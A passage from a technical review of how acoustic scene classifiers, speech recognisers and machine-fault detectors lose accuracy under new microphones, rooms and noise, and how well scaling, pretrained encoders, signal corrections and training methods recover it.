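For machine sounds, extra capacity could make a detector miss faults even if the conditions never changed, because an autoencoder with a wider bottleneck could reproduce faulty sounds as well as healthy ones. This does not show whether a larger detector copes worse with a new machine speed or new noise.

### Causes by task

In the table, "shown by experiment" means researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. "Suggested by correlation" means the loss varies with the supposed cause or the evidence is indirect.

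| Cause | Acoustic scenes | Speech recognition | Machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven coverage | Cities: shown by experiment, size uncertain. Devices: suggested by correlation | Echo and noise: shown by experiment. Age and accent: suggested by correlation | Shown by experiment |
| Misleading cues | Device: shown by experiment, but the effect is small. City: suggested by correlation | Captions over silence: suggested by correlation | Background noise: suggested by correlation |
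| Likely text in place of speech | Does not apply | Shown by experiment | Does not apply |
| Excess capacity | Width: experiment shows the opposite. Depth: harm shown by experiment | Correlation suggests the opposite, except perhaps on recordings without speech | Untested |

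## Do larger models and more training data close the gap?

Larger models and more training data close only part of the gap. Recent speech recognisers lose far less accuracy to echo and distance than older ones, but most still get more than half the words wrong when several people talk in the background. For scenes and machine sounds, large pretrained encoders usually raise accuracy in both familiar and new conditions, so much of the gap between them remains.

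### Effective robustness

A more accurate recogniser usually does better everywhere, so a good score in a new room doesn't show that it copes well with the change itself. Effective robustness allows for this:

effective robustness = error predicted from a familiar benchmark − actual error on new recordings

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the results of many other models. Suppose recognisers with a WER of 3% on audiobooks typically have 30% in meetings, and those with 2% typically have 25%. A new recogniser with 3% on audiobooks and 20% in meetings has an effective robustness of 10 points. One with 2% on audiobooks and 25% in meetings has none, because its meeting WER is what the curve predicts.

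*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper and compared it with a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks. Whisper Large V2 and the Wav2Vec 2.0 model both had a word error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech. On 13 other English test sets, the average error rate was 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for Wav2Vec 2.0.

Most of those sets differ from clean audiobooks in accent, vocabulary and speaking style as well as sound. The AMI meetings show the effect of distance more clearly, because different microphones recorded the same words. From the worn microphones to one across the room, WER rose from 16.9% to 36.4% for Whisper and from 37.0% to 67.6% for Wav2Vec 2.0. The increase was about 20 points for Whisper and 31 for Wav2Vec 2.0, so roughly two thirds of the loss remained with Whisper.

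Radford and colleagues also added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings. Many of the 14 other models they tested beat Whisper when there was very little noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, but all of them did worse than Whisper below 10 dB.

Whisper Large has 1.55 billion parameters, but size alone can't explain these results. The smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters, had a word error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech and still roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other test sets. The training data are a likelier explanation, because Whisper's 680,000 hours of transcribed audio came from the internet and covered many places and kinds of equipment.

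### Size within a family of speech models

Models from one family usually share a design and much of their training data, so they give a fairer test of size. Shah and colleagues compared several families in *Speech Robust Bench*. The table gives their degradation scores for three versions of Whisper, where lower is better:

| Version | Parameters | WER, clean speech | Background noise | Rooms and echo | Filters, resampling and volume | Average without attacks |
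|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74 million | 9.6% | 8.7 | 17.9 | 88.8 | 33.6 |
| Medium | 769 million | 7.9% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 27.8 | 15.4 |
| Large-v2 | 1,550 million | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 12.7 | 13.0 |

Whisper medium has ten times as many parameters as base, and its scores for noise and echo are about 70% lower. Large-v2 is twice the size of medium but scores about the same on both. Its average score is better than medium's, and almost three quarters of that improvement comes from filters, resampling and volume changes. Even that may not be due to size, because OpenAI trained large-v2 for 2.5 times as many passes through the data and added techniques to reduce overfitting.

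Larger versions were also more robust in the Parakeet and Wav2Vec 2.0 families, but not in HuBERT. The largest HuBERT has nearly a billion parameters and was trained on 60,000 hours of speech, but its scores for noise (15.5) and echo (26.4) are worse than those of Whisper base, which is about 13 times smaller.

In *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami found that echo added less to the WER of larger models: 15.5 points for Whisper tiny, 11.4 for base, 7.4 for small, 5.9 for medium and 2.3 for Large V3. In the same test, the character error rate added by echo fell from 3.8 points for tiny to 1.8 for base, 1.0 for small and 0.5 for medium, but rose to 1.4 for Large V3.

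The size of the increases in WER is also doubtful. For Whisper small, *Whisper-RIR-Mega* gives an increase of 7.4 points, but Goswami measured only 2.5 points, from 5.2% to 7.7%, in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, another benchmark built from LibriSpeech and the same collection of rooms. The two echo benchmarks by Goswami and by Shah and colleagues agree that echo raises WER more for very small models, but they give little reason to expect much improvement from models larger than medium.

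### Speech models of 2025 and 2026

Many recent recognisers attach a language model to an audio encoder. Such models led the public ranking that *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) described in October 2025, but size itself improved accuracy little. IBM's Granite Speech averaged a word error rate of 5.74% over eight English test sets with 8 billion parameters and 6.00% with 2 billion. NVIDIA's Parakeet, with only 0.6 billion, averaged 6.05%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper Large V3. On recordings longer than 30 seconds, Whisper did better than Parakeet, at 6.43% against 6.91%.

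Srivastav and colleagues leave distant speech to future work, so we can learn little about the gap from these averages. The 2026 tests described earlier are more informative. Mansoor and colleagues compared eleven systems, including Qwen3-ASR, a 1.7-billion-parameter recogniser built on a language model. It came second when there were several background talkers but last when the microphone was distant in a quiet room. Whisper Large V3, released in 2023, handled background talkers better than newer services from Google and OpenAI.

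A newer speech recognition system with a language model is not necessarily more robust. GPT-4o Transcribe and Qwen2-Audio both include a language model, but in the WildASR benchmark by Tay and colleagues, simulated landline calls in English hardly affected GPT-4o Transcribe and made Qwen2-Audio get almost half the words wrong. These tests can't show what scale contributes, because the companies behind most commercial systems don't publish model sizes or training data.

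### Large encoders for acoustic scenes

PaSST and BEATs are transformers, networks that compare every part of the spectrogram with every other part. Both were trained on AudioSet, a collection of about two million clips from online videos. BEATs has about 90 million parameters, according to *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026). That is about 1,400 times as many as the baseline for the 2025 scene challenge. PaSST is similar in size to BEATs.

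Masoudian and colleagues trained PaSST on six TAU devices, and it scored 55.1% on three unfamiliar simulated ones. In Schmid and colleagues' results, the small baseline averaged 46.0% on three such devices before any tuning to particular devices. PaSST was about nine points more accurate, but it had most of that advantage on familiar simulated devices too, since moving to unfamiliar ones lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points and the baseline's by 3.6. This comparison is rough because the two networks also differ in design and pretraining, and perhaps in how much TAU audio they trained on.

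Pretraining does not replace recordings from the devices a model will be used on. When Dileep, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaSST on device A alone, it did much worse on the five other devices than the small challenge baseline, which had been trained on some clips from each of them.

The challenge's size limit kept entrants from submitting large encoders, but many used them as teachers, training a small network to imitate the large one's outputs. Two teams used BEATs as a teacher. On new devices, Karasin's team tied for the best score and Zhou's did worse than the baseline, so a large teacher evidently does not guarantee that the small network will be robust.

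Karasin's winning team was the only one to add a second collection of scene recordings, CochlScene. Volunteers recorded its 76,115 ten-second clips, about 211 hours in total, mostly in Korea. The clips cover 13 types of scene. Some, such as buses and parks, also occur in TAU, but others, such as restrooms and lifts, do not.

Pretraining on CochlScene before training on TAU raised accuracy by 3.4 points for CP-Mobile, a small convolutional network, and by 6.1 points for the larger CP-ResNet. It brought little or no improvement for the transformers PaSST and BEATs. They had probably already learned from AudioSet most of what they could learn from CochlScene, though their different architecture could also explain the result.

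These gains are averages over known and new devices, so they don't show that the gap narrowed, and neither do the final results. Zhang's team, which did not use CochlScene, matched the winner on new devices. The winner scored higher overall because it did better on known devices, for which it had specialised models.

### Frozen encoders for machine sounds

An encoder is frozen if its internal numbers stay as pretraining left them. A detector can use one without any training on machine sounds:

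1. The encoder turns each healthy clip into a series of embeddings, one for each short stretch of time. The software averages them over time and stores the result.
2. It treats each new clip in the same way.
3. The anomaly score is the distance from the new clip to the nearest stored one.

With e(x) for the averaged embedding of clip x, the formula is:

score(x) = minimum over all stored clips y of ‖e(x) − e(y)‖

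To monitor a different machine, an installer only has to replace the stored clips.

In *Deep Generic Representations for Domain-Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection*, Saengthong and Shinozaki (2024) applied this method with BEATs to the 2023 DCASE test machines. They averaged over time but kept eight frequency regions separate, which gives 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers per clip. Averaging over frequency as well lowered the AUC from 78.9% to 75.1%, probably because many faults change only part of the frequency range.

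Their official score was 73.8%, compared with 68.1% for the best trained system they cite and 61.1% for the autoencoder. However, this includes two corrections for the shortage of target clips. Without these, the score was 67.3%:

| Detector | AUC, source | AUC, target | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 78.7% | 53.1% | 61.1% |
| Frozen BEATs, no corrections | 84.8% | 60.8% | 67.3% |
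| Frozen BEATs, both corrections | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.8% |

The frozen encoder improved both AUC values by 6 to 8 points but narrowed the difference between them only from 26 points to 24. The corrections then removed most of the remaining difference without changing the encoder. Evidently, BEATs represented the faults well enough in both domains, but the scores were not comparable between domains.

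The 73.8% is also optimistic because Saengthong and Shinozaki used the encoder layer that did best for each machine, which an installer can't identify without recordings of faults. One of the corrections also requires knowing which domain each test clip comes from, as *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings* points out.

That 2026 paper tested frozen encoders under stricter rules, with the same settings for all machines and no domain labels. Its detectors also normalise the scores and give more weight to unusual moments when averaging over time. These are the official scores on the final test machines of five challenges:

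| Challenge | Official baseline | Frozen BEATs | Best trained system listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (same conditions in training and test) | 70.0% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| 2022 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
| 2023 | 61.1% | 70.8% | 74.2% |
| 2024 | 56.5% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| 2025 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

A frozen BEATs encoder outperformed the baseline every year, but outperformed the best trained system only in 2025. The paper suggests that trained systems had learned to use background noise, which differed between machines in that year's data. A frozen encoder can't learn to do this because it isn't trained on the challenge recordings.

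### When frozen encoders fail

In *First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection with Frozen General Audio Encoders*, Glitza, Becker and Martin (2026) found that the choice of encoder matters on the 2026 development data. They combined two frozen encoders with two scoring methods. FISHER was trained on 17,000 hours of audio, and the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) on about 20,000 AudioSet clips, or about 56 hours. One scoring method uses the nearest stored clip, and the other uses a Gaussian mixture, which models the embeddings of healthy sounds as a few overlapping Gaussian distributions.

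| System | AUC, source | AUC, target | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, simple mode | 67.5% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Autoencoder, selective Mahalanobis | 67.2% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| FISHER, nearest clip | 69.7% | 56.2% | 58.2% |
| FISHER, Gaussian mixture | 70.3% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| AST, nearest clip | 63.2% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| AST, Gaussian mixture | 58.8% | 44.0% | 48.4% |

Only one of the four systems beat both versions of the official baseline, and the two that used the AST lost to both. Glitza and colleagues blame the AST's small training set. This is plausible because the AST was at least about as large as FISHER, but the two encoders were also trained in different ways, which could explain the result too. Even the best system's score dropped 13.5 points between source and target, compared with 12.1 points for the Mahalanobis baseline.

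A strong encoder can widen the gap. In *Noise-Aware First-Shot Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection*, Shokriazar, Moradi and colleagues (2026) used BEATs with noise reduction on the same data. On the fan, one BEATs component had an AUC of 71.3% in the source domain and 40.6% in the target domain, compared with 61.5% and 46.9% for the simple autoencoder. Their complete system combined four detectors based on BEATs and another encoder, EAT, and reached an official score of 62.4%. When they set the four detectors' weights with each machine left out in turn, the average was 61.5%, still well above the baseline.

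More parameters or training hours do not reliably make a better encoder for machine sounds. Across the five challenges in *Temporal Pooling Strategies*, the mean scores with plain averaging over time were 67.0% for BEATs, 65.6% for the large version of EAT, 64.7% for OpenL3 and 63.1% for Dasheng. EAT-large scored lower than BEATs even though it has 302 million parameters, more than three times as many. Dasheng had the lowest score of the four but, according to *Anomalous Sound Detection Meets Noise-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), learned from 272,000 hours of varied audio, about 50 times the length of AudioSet.

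Performance on general sounds also does not reliably predict which encoder will detect faults best. Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, compared eight frozen encoders from three families, and the one best at labelling AudioSet clips was not consistently the best at detecting faults.

The scoring method can matter more than the choice of encoder. In *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested four ways of turning embeddings from one frozen BEATs encoder into scores. The choice changed the target AUC by 13.8 points on average and by 53.8 points at most. The four encoders above differ by only four points.

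### Parameters, hours and variety

Scale can mean more parameters, more hours of training audio, or audio from more rooms, devices and speakers. Most comparisons change at least two of these at once.

The number of parameters is the easiest factor to isolate. The original Whisper models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so the gains from base to medium are good evidence that size helps against echo and noise. For scenes, Koutini and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier that wider networks did better on new devices when trained on the same clips. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of a pretrained encoder's size for machine sounds.

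For hours, Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized Whisper on parts of its dataset and measured the average WER on 12 English test sets:

| Hours of training audio | Average WER |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The hours include other languages and translation, so the amount of English transcription was smaller. Quadrupling the smallest set halved the error rate, but the last step, a further 12.5-fold increase in hours, lowered it by only one percentage point. These diminishing returns may be why Shah and colleagues found little connection between training hours and robustness across models. Their comparison also counts an hour of audiobooks the same as an hour of varied internet audio.

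The Whisper experiment holds model size constant but does not separate the effect of more training audio from that of more varied audio, because a larger sample of internet audio also contains more voices, rooms and microphones. It measures overall accuracy rather than the drop in accuracy from familiar to new conditions.

Variety in the training data has the strongest circumstantial support, but none of these studies isolates its effect. HuBERT was a large model trained on plenty of audio but did badly with echo, while the small scene baseline did well on devices it had trained on. But Whisper's training data had more hours than HuBERT's as well as more variety, and the scene baseline's extra recordings came from the same devices used in the test.

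Adding unrelated variety to the training data can raise error rates. Parakeet's average English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when NVIDIA extended it from English to 25 languages, and Canary's rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when it went from four languages to 25. Radford and colleagues found that training on many languages and tasks at once made small models worse but did not harm sufficiently large ones, so the effect of variety may depend on model size.

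A direct test would be to train the same network twice on the same number of hours and the same kind of speech or machines, once with recordings from a few rooms and microphones and once with recordings from many. Testing both versions in rooms and on microphones that neither training set included would show how much variety alone affects performance.

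## Which repairs work, and how much do they recover?

In controlled comparisons, the repairs that work usually recover between a sixth and three quarters of the score lost under new conditions. They change the sound before it reaches the model, the model's training, or the trained model and its scores. Several require recordings from the new device. Cleaning up noisy speech often adds errors.

### Correcting for the microphone

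A new microphone adds a nearly constant amount to each frequency band, so a developer who can estimate that amount can remove it. Kośmider does this by averaging the log strength A of the sound at each frequency over many recordings from each device. The correction from device d to a reference device r is

log C(f) = average of log A_r(f) − average of log A_d(f)

If a phone averages 0.7 less than the reference device at some frequency, the software adds 0.7 at that frequency to every clip from that phone. The two devices have to record a similar mix of sounds, though not necessarily at the same time. If all the phone's clips came from parks, the correction would also remove some of the sound of parks.

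Kośmider tested this on TAU recordings with a small network trained on 40 hours from device A and three hours from each of two phones:

| Correction | Device A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 59.2% | 61.2% |
| Subtract each clip's own average | 63.9% | 61.4% | 67.1% |
| Spectrum correction | 73.1% | 65.9% | 71.4% |

Subtracting each clip's average helped on the phones but lowered the score on device A by almost eight points, as one would expect if it also removes the acoustics of the place. Spectrum correction averages over many places and largely avoids this problem. A single ten-second clip per device gave nearly the full benefit, with 65.6% on B and 69.0% on C.

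These gains are good evidence that much of the loss on the two phones came from a constant shift and that the recordings still contained the information needed to classify them. But the method works only if the developer knows which device recorded a clip and has a sample from that device. The winner of the 2019 device task used this method and did badly on the GoPro, for which it had no correction.

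Other methods normalise each clip without identifying the device. *Domain Generalization on Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification using Residual Normalization* (2021) starts from the clip's own mean μ and standard deviation σ in each band:

normalised value = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Because this step also discards useful information about the scene, the method adds a scaled-down copy of the original input to the result. *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar compromise, which won the 2021 device task.

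### Cleaning up speech

Speech enhancement software is meant to remove noise before the audio reaches the recogniser. In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested MetricGAN+, a widely used enhancer, on 500 mock medical consultations. The enhancer multiplies each point of the spectrogram by a mask value, which should be small where noise dominates. Its developers trained it to improve measures of how good speech sounds to people.

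The researchers transcribed the recordings with four recognisers, in the original version and with nine kinds of added noise. Enhancement increased the errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition. With background noise at an SNR of 10 dB, it raised the error rate of Whisper Large V3 from 8.8% to 25.8%, and that of the best system, Parrotlet-a, from 4.2% to 9.2%. Even without added noise, it raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The researchers tested only one enhancer. They work at EkaCare, which makes Parrotlet-a, but enhancement also increased the errors of all three recognisers from other developers.

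SAM-Audio, a newer and more general tool, had the same effect. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) used it to extract the voice from 824 noisy English recordings. This brought the audio almost 4 dB closer to the clean recordings on average, but raised Whisper base's WER from 10.5% to 21.7%. Their results for two other versions of Whisper are unusable because both had error rates above 100% before any processing.

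A likely explanation is that Whisper was trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the artefacts that enhancers introduce, though neither study tested this directly. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) offers some indirect support. Enhancement could help an unmodified Whisper recognise the speech of people with dysarthria, an impairment of articulation, but it generally brought no further gain once the researchers had fine-tuned Whisper on dysarthric speech. Fine-tuning also made Whisper much worse at recognising typical speech on one of the two datasets.

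Devices with several microphones can clean up speech more safely. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues recommend a linear filter, which adds up the microphone signals y with a weight w for each microphone and frequency:

estimate(t, f) = w₁(f)·y₁(t, f) + w₂(f)·y₂(t, f) + …

The weights line up the copies of the voice so that they reinforce each other, while noise from other directions partly cancels. If the noise were independent at each microphone, M microphones would raise the SNR by 10·log₁₀(M) decibels, or 7.8 dB for the six on the tablet that recorded the CHiME-3 data. The weights stay the same from slice to slice, unlike a mask, so the filter avoids the brief artificial tones that masks can introduce.

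A related filter reduces echo without a measured impulse response. It predicts the late echo in each slice from earlier slices and subtracts the prediction. It leaves out roughly the most recent 50 milliseconds, because reflections that arrive that soon help the recogniser.

Such processing can bring large gains, as it did on the CHiME-3 recordings, but it is no help with recordings from a single microphone.

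### A second microphone for machine noise

The 2026 machine-sound challenge supplied a second, more distant microphone that picks up mostly noise. Fujimura, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *The MERL Systems for DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, describe how the winning team used it:

1. They simulated thousands of small rooms, each with a sound source 5 centimetres from the near microphone, a far microphone up to a metre away, and noise from the four corners. The sounds came from public collections, not from the challenge's machines.
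2. They added new layers to the frozen encoder BEATs. Both recordings pass through BEATs, and each new layer uses the embeddings of the far recording to correct those of the near one.
3. They trained only the new layers, so that the output for a noisy pair of recordings would match BEATs's output for the clean sound.
4. They fine-tuned the encoder on healthy machine clips by training it to classify machine settings. For machines without published settings, they grouped similar clips and used the groups as labels.
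5. They stored the healthy clips' embeddings separately for each frequency region. The anomaly score averages the distances to the nearest stored clip in each region, so a new combination of familiar machine sound and familiar noise raises the score less.
6. They compensated for the shortage of target clips and averaged the scores of several encoders.

With s for the clean sound, x for the near recording and n for the far one, the training in step 3 minimises

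‖BEATs(s) − new encoder(x, n)‖²

The team also modified a second encoder, EAT, in the same way. The table gives official scores on the development machines, with the same scoring method throughout. The last column is the harmonic mean recalculated without the valve.

| Encoder | All seven machine sets | Without the valve |
|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 60.3% | 59.3% |
| BEATs with noise reference | 63.2% | 60.0% |
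| BEATs with noise reference and fine-tuning | 63.9% | 60.6% |
| EAT | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| EAT with noise reference | 63.1% | 60.1% |
| EAT with noise reference and fine-tuning | 64.4% | 61.3% |

The noise reference raised BEATs' score by 2.9 points, but most of that gain came from the valve, where the score rose from 66.6% to 93.3%. On the other six sets together, the gain was only 0.6 points for BEATs and 2.1 for EAT. The valve may benefit so much because it makes brief sounds with noise in between.

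The second microphone is not enough by itself. In *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a model on the relation between the two channels in healthy clips, but it did no better than their existing system. Fujimura and colleagues simulated their training pairs, so they had clean sounds to use as targets. They also trained for the embeddings that the detector uses, whereas MetricGAN+ is trained to make speech sound good. Either difference could explain why their approach helps when speech enhancement often fails.

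The simulated rooms closely copy the challenge's laboratory, where loudspeakers in the corners play the noise. The system's win on five new machines shows that the method carries over from simulated to recorded sound, but those recordings came from the same kind of laboratory. In a factory, the noise might come from one large machine close to both microphones.

An earlier version, *NABEATs* (Fujimura, Masuyama and colleagues, 2026), may be a cheaper alternative for sites with only one microphone. The paper uses a noise reference in the same way and reports improvements even with types of noise absent from training. The reference is a noise-only stretch of the same recording, so the method would suit machines that pause.

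### Training on artificial devices

Developers can also imitate new microphones during training. One way is to convolve training clips with impulse responses measured on other devices. Another, Freq-MixStyle, needs no extra recordings. In each frequency band, it replaces a clip's mean μ and standard deviation σ with a mixture of its own values and those of a randomly chosen second clip, μ₂ and σ₂:

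μ_mix = λμ + (1 − λ)μ₂

σ_mix = λσ + (1 − λ)σ₂

new value = σ_mix × (x − μ)/σ + μ_mix

Suppose a band has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first clip, and −6 and 2 in the second, and the random weight λ is 0.7. The new mean is −4.6 and the new standard deviation is 1.3, so a value of −3 in the first clip becomes −3.3. The first clip keeps its label and its pattern over time but has a different average spectrum, much as if another microphone had recorded it. The network therefore learns to rely less on the average spectrum.

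Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation*, compared the two methods on one-second TAU clips. Their 66 impulse responses came mostly from vintage microphones. They also tested mixup, which blends pairs of clips and their labels and is not specific to device differences. CP-ResNet has about 4 million parameters, its small version has fewer than 128,000, and PaSST has 85 million. The new devices are S4 to S6.

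| Training | CP-ResNet, device A | CP-ResNet, new devices | Small CP-ResNet, new devices | PaSST, new devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 70.8% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 55.9% |
| Mixup | 70.8% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.3% |
| Impulse responses | 70.9% | 52.9% | 47.2% | 58.5% |
| Freq-MixStyle | 71.7% | 57.9% | 45.9% | 58.0% |
| Both device methods | 69.2% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 59.2% |

Together, the two device methods raised CP-ResNet's accuracy on new devices by 11 points, to the level of PaSST, a network about 20 times as large. Accuracy on device A fell slightly, by 1.5 points for CP-ResNet and PaSST and by 2.5 for the small network. PaSST gained less on new devices, probably because its pretraining data, AudioSet, already included recordings from many kinds of microphone. On ten-second clips, the length it was pretrained on, the two methods together left its accuracy on new devices at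 74.3%.

However, the organisers also simulated S4 to S6 with impulse responses, so the training imitates the same kind of change that the test contains. Real devices bring other changes, and the 2025 scene challenge results are less encouraging for those. Six of the eleven teams that beat the baseline used impulse responses, according to Schmid and colleagues' list of methods. The best entries from those six teams averaged 53.7% on new devices, against 53.8% for the other five. One weak entry lowers the first average, and the teams differed in many other ways. But the winner used both device methods and still did no better than the baseline on the GoPro.

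The same limit applies to simulated room echo. Morocutti and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved speech recognition when the researchers carefully chose impulse responses to match the target rooms.

### Training on simulated speech conditions

Most training of this kind covers one or two distortions at a time. In *Mega-ASR*, Xie, Pang and colleagues (2026) simulated seven: noise, distance, obstacles, echo, recording faults, electronic distortion and gaps in transmission. They combined these into 54 plausible mixtures, such as distance with echo in a church, and produced 2.4 million clips. They trained Qwen3-ASR on these clips, leaving out those with more than 70% of the words transcribed wrongly, which made training unstable.

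On the VOiCES recordings from real rooms, the average WER fell from 8.9% to 7.4%. Ordinary training on the simulated clips accounted for only 0.6 points of this drop. Introducing the clips in order of difficulty, and training the audio encoder before the language model, contributed another 0.7 points. The last 0.2 came from reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for near-miss words and for keeping the sentence structure. The training method therefore mattered at least as much as the simulated data.

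Xie and colleagues also collected 1,500 real recordings to compare with simulated test clips. The table gives error rates before and after training:

| Condition | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7.5% → 6.3% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| Distance | 2.2% → 2.4% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
| Echo | 10.4% → 8.6% | 14.6% → 12.6% |
| Recording faults | 9.6% → 7.7% | 19.4% → 14.2% |
| Electronic distortion | 1.5% → 1.7% | 3.4% → 3.7% |
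| Gaps in transmission | 4.2% → 2.6% | 4.2% → 2.6% |
| Several at once | 3.3% → 2.7% | 5.4% → 4.6% |

In most conditions, the error rate fell by a similar proportion on real and simulated clips, so the benefit of the training extended to real recordings. One reason may be that the researchers repeatedly adjusted the simulator to match real recordings. The error rate did not fall on clips recorded at a distance, but the original model already made few errors on them.

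The gains on public test sets may be slightly too high. The researchers used one of those sets to decide how difficult the training clips should be. VOiCES also takes its speech from LibriSpeech, one of the training sources, so the training data may have included some of the test sentences. Error rates remain high in the hardest conditions. With babble and a far microphone in one VOiCES room, WER fell only from 54.0% to 45.7%.

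The training slightly harmed recognition of ordinary speech. WER rose from 1.6% to 1.8% on clean LibriSpeech and from 6.3% to 7.4% on recordings from the European Parliament. Xie and colleagues avoided this by adding a small classifier that sends clean recordings to the original model and degraded ones to the new model. Both error rates then returned to their original levels, and the VOiCES result stayed at 7.4%.

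### Making anomaly scores comparable

Detectors that measure the distance to the nearest healthy clip tend to give higher scores in the target domain, which has only ten reference clips. One remedy is to add artificial clips with SMOTE, a standard method for imbalanced datasets. It places each one at a random point on the line between two neighbouring target clips in embedding space.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues instead correct each distance for how tightly packed the reference clips are. With d for distance and y₁ to y_K for the K nearest neighbours of reference clip y, the score is

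score(x) = minimum over all y of d(x, y) / [d(y, y₁) + … + d(y, y_K)]

They recommend K = 1, which makes the divisor the distance from y to its closest neighbour. Suppose neighbouring source clips are 0.02 apart and neighbouring target clips are 0.08 apart. A faulty source clip lies 0.06 from the nearest source clip, and a healthy target clip lies 0.08 from the nearest target clip. With raw distance, the healthy clip gets the higher anomaly score. After division, the faulty clip scores 0.06/0.02 = 3 and the healthy one 0.08/0.08 = 1. This assumes the two domains are far enough apart that each clip's closest match comes from its own domain.

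If they are closer together, the method can hide faults. When the faulty source clip is also 0.12 from a target clip, its score falls to 0.12/0.08 = 1.5. This may be one reason why the correction lowers results in the source domain. The table shows average scores for five detectors on the data of four challenges:

| Method | Source | Target | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest clip, uncorrected | 65.0% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
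| SMOTE | 63.9% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Standardising scores in each domain | 61.9% | 58.9% | 61.4% |
| Local density, dividing | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Local density, subtracting | 62.4% | 60.5% | 62.0% |

The local-density method needs no retraining or domain labels, and it adds almost no work when a new clip arrives because developers can calculate the divisors in advance. Standardising scores gives similar results but requires both domain labels and a whole batch of test clips, which a factory detector does not have when it must judge the latest clip.

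Larger values of K sharply lowered scores on some data. In *Mind the Gap*, Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026) attribute this to neighbourhoods that extend from one cluster of clips into another. They choose K separately for each reference clip by looking for a sudden jump in distance.

Results from the 2026 challenge are less favourable. Zhang and Li's best version with local-density correction scored 55.6%, compared with 61.4% for the system they submitted. They found that such corrections could raise the anomaly scores of the most unusual healthy clips, which matters most when false alarms must be rare. Their correction may differ in detail from the one in the table.

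The MERL team's results suggest that the best choice depends on the machine. Its two fine-tuned encoders, each with density-based rescaling, scored 53.5% and 54.3% on the recorded toy cars. Combining the encoders and replacing the rescaling with SMOTE raised the score to 70.7%. On the bearings, the same change lowered the score from 65.9% and 62.6% to 59.2%. An installer without recordings of faults could not tell which method to use.

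### Adjusting a finished model

A developer with labelled recordings from a device can train a copy of the model further on that device alone. Three teams in the 2025 scene challenge published results before and after this step. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| System | Device A | Phones B and C | S1 to S3 | Average over nine devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | +1.2 | +3.9 | +0.5 | 50.7% → 51.9% |
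| Jeong and Kim | +5.5 | +7.9 | +2.9 | 54.6% → 57.9% |
| Karasin and colleagues | +4.3 | +3.8 | +1.6 | 60.2% → 62.0% |

*Adaptive Knowledge Distillation Using a Device-Aware Teacher for Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification* (Jeong and Kim, 2025) reports the largest gains. The averages include three unknown devices, which use the unchanged general model. Part of the improvement probably comes from longer training rather than adaptation, since accuracy also rose on device A, where the general model already performed best.

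Another reason the winning team's figures are optimistic is that Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific External Data Pre-Training and Device-Aware Distillation*, kept whichever saved version of each model did best on the test clips. When they always used the last version instead, the average was 58.7%, so the choice of version made more difference than the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also requires the software to identify each device and store a model for it. One team reduced the storage by adjusting only the last layer, which turns embeddings into scene labels.

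Test-time adaptation needs no labels, because the model adjusts itself to each new recording. The speech method SUTA, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first to adapt to single utterances, changes the recogniser so as to lower the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over the possible next pieces of text, and p is the probability of each. Entropy measures how undecided the recogniser is, so it is 0.67 for two candidates at 60% and 40%, but 0.33 at 90% and 10%. It falls by the same amount whether the recogniser becomes more confident in the right word or the wrong one, so in principle the method could reinforce the stock phrases that Whisper produces when the audio is silent.

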